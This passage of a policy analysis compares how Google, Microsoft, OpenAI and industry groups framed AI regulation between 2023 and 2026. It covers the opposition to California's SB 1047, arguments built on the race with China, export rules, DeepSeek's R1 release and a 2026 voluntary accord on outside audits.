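| Smith, May 2025 | China | Hardly mentioned | Not weighed against each other | Permits, electricity, skills, exports |

### What had changed by 2025

OpenAI and the associations had already made much of Google's 2025 case in 2024. They claimed that America's lead was at risk, that the federal government should write the rules, and that states would interfere.

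The rivalry with China was far more prominent in 2025, however. In 2024 the associations mostly used it to support other objections. Daylami raised it after saying the bill was broken at its core, and Franklin spent more words on tax revenue. In 2025 Google and Smith used it to justify nearly everything else they asked for, including ordinary business requests such as quicker permits for data centres.

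The companies also wanted different things from the government. SB 1047's opponents were trying to stop a law, so they had little reason to ask for more than its defeat and some federal standards. The 2025 texts contain long lists of requests for public help, many of them unrelated to safety.

Google and Microsoft also used the competition argument against federal policy. Before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, partly to keep them from reaching China. Both companies objected, and Google wrote that the rule put too heavy a burden on American cloud companies. They argued that America would win by selling its technology widely, not by withholding it as the administration thought. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025. Export controls had hardly come up in 2024, apart from Kwon's remark that they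 were a federal responsibility and Ramaswamy's complaint that old limits on supercomputers would now apply to an iPhone.

Google seems to have first claimed in 2025 that policymakers had worried too much about risk. NetChoice had come close to saying this earlier, while Friend had said only that SB 1047 would not deal with the risks that mattered. Google's 2025 position went further, because a complaint about the overall balance of AI policy can be used against a well-designed safety law as easily as a bad one.

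Microsoft took a neutral position in 2024 and stated its preference in one sentence, which is too little to compare with the 2025 essay. The larger contrast is with Smith's 2023 proposals, in which he asked for government licences.

### Did the companies change, or only their readers?

A letter about a state bill and a submission to the Trump White House are written for different readers. State legislators care about jobs in their districts, so lobbyists write to them about companies leaving. The White House had asked for ideas for preserving American dominance and sparing the industry unnecessary burdens, and Google answered in those terms. The senators who heard Smith in May had titled their hearing "Winning the AI Race".

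This explains a good deal, but the allies' letters show its limits. Ramaswamy, Franklin, Daylami and Kwon all raised foreign rivals in their letters to California officials. If OpenAI could make that argument to a state senator, Google could have made it too.

Google also used this language in public. On 4 February 2025 James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind wrote on the company's blog that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. The post announced new AI principles, which dropped Google's earlier promise not to build AI for weapons. Although they were writing for the public, Manyika and Hassabis must have known that Donald Trump had just taken office.

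The explanations would be easier to separate if someone had addressed the same readers on the same subject in both periods. Two cases come close.

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet lobbied Californian lawmakers in both 2024 and 2025. Their comments on SB 53, as reported by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentioned foreign rivals no more than their 2024 comments had. They brought up DeepSeek to complain that the bill exempted small developers. The associations' language to the state did not follow the change in Washington, which supports the explanation that the arguments differed because the readers differed.

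Smith's testimony is the other case. In September 2023 he told one Senate committee that he liked a framework for licensing advanced AI, and in May 2025 he told another that the United States had to win the AI race. Microsoft may have changed its opinion in between, but the Democrats had also lost their Senate majority, a new president had taken office, and the second committee had asked a different question. Any one of these could also explain the new testimony.

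#### A new administration

The change of president explains the companies' requests better than it explains their view of risk. In 2024 the bill's opponents could point to Biden's executive order and the AI Safety Institute as the federal alternative to SB 1047. The order was revoked in January 2025, and recommending it to the new administration would have been futile.

Both sides knew in 2024 that the order might be repealed. The Markup reported that the Republican platform, adopted that July, promised to repeal it, and that Wiener used this as an argument for acting at once. Daylami answered that the "unknown outcomes of upcoming elections" should not push California into hasty policy, because the state could always act the following year. California did pass SB 53 the following year. But Daylami and her coalition were recommending a federal programme that might have had only four months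 left. They may have thought it would survive in some form, or cared more about stopping the bill than about what replaced it.

#### An old theme

Companies had also been talking about foreign competition for years. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, warned in 2021 that America was unprepared to compete with China in AI. Its members included Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, who had run AI for Google Cloud. In April 2023 Smith told the newspaper Nikkei that the three organisations leading the field were Microsoft with OpenAI, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A month later Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, introduced the company's policy paper by predicting that economies that embraced AI would outcompete slower ones.

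The companies were therefore already citing the rivalry before 2025. In 2023 they mentioned it alongside proposals for safety rules, as OpenAI still did in August 2024. Since then, the main change has been in what they present alongside it.

#### DeepSeek

A company may also change its argument because the facts have changed. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and investors and politicians took it as proof that China was much closer to the United States in AI than they had thought. That would be a good reason for Google to be more worried in March than it had been the previous summer. But R1 cannot explain Smith's essay, which came out 17 days earlier. DeepSeek had released an impressive earlier model at the end of December, but an essay about a year's investment and national export policy is unlikely to have been a response to the previous week's news.

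Together these explanations account well for the prominence of the rivalry in 2025 and for the companies' new requests, but less well for Google's complaint about attention to risk. The White House had invited comments on burdensome rules, and Google could have answered fully without saying that policymakers had been too concerned with danger. Google may have believed this in 2024 and kept quiet, come to believe it later, or written it to please the administration. The published record doesn't show which, but in each case Google told the new administration something that, as far as anyone can tell, it had not told California's legislators.

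### Slowing down in 2026

In September 2026 some AI company leaders proposed slowing down, although that looks like a way to lose if the United States is in a race. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advanced, and for countries to cooperate. Hassabis endorsed the call to slow frontier development.

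Nineteen months earlier, Hassabis had co-signed Google's statement that democracies should lead in AI. A person can hold that view and still support slower development if rivals slow down too, which is why Amodei's plan included international cooperation. Without that cooperation the two views conflict, and the companies' 2025 arguments would give Hassabis a reason not to slow down. His endorsement shows that a senior figure at Google did not consider competition with China a sufficient reason for speed. He runs Google's main AI laboratory, so his opinion matters more than an ordinary employee's, but it did not commit Google to train any model more slowly.

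Google made a more limited commitment on 29 September, when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The signatories agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. SB 1047, which Google opposed, would also have required internal controls and a yearly outside audit. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could consistently reject the bill and accept the accord if it objected to enforcement, a state's involvement or details of the audits. Google would find it harder to argue that outside audits are unreasonable in themselves.

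The accord did not set a slower pace or end the competitiveness argument in Washington. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed, and its view on slowing down is less clear than Google's. The nearest statement came earlier, in a November 2025 essay on "humanist superintelligence" by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division. He rejected the idea of a race to build AI with general human abilities and argued for systems with firm limits that kept people in control. Six months before, Smith had told the Senate how America could win a race with China. Smith was talking about selling technology abroad and Suleyman about what to build, so the two do not quite contradict each other, but it is hard to tell which position was Microsoft's policy.

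Microsoft's absence from the accord may mean only that the White House did not invite it. The list included the chip maker Nvidia, so it was not restricted to companies best known for their AI models. Microsoft would have had little reason to object to the accord's auditors, since it had recommended outside tests in 2023.
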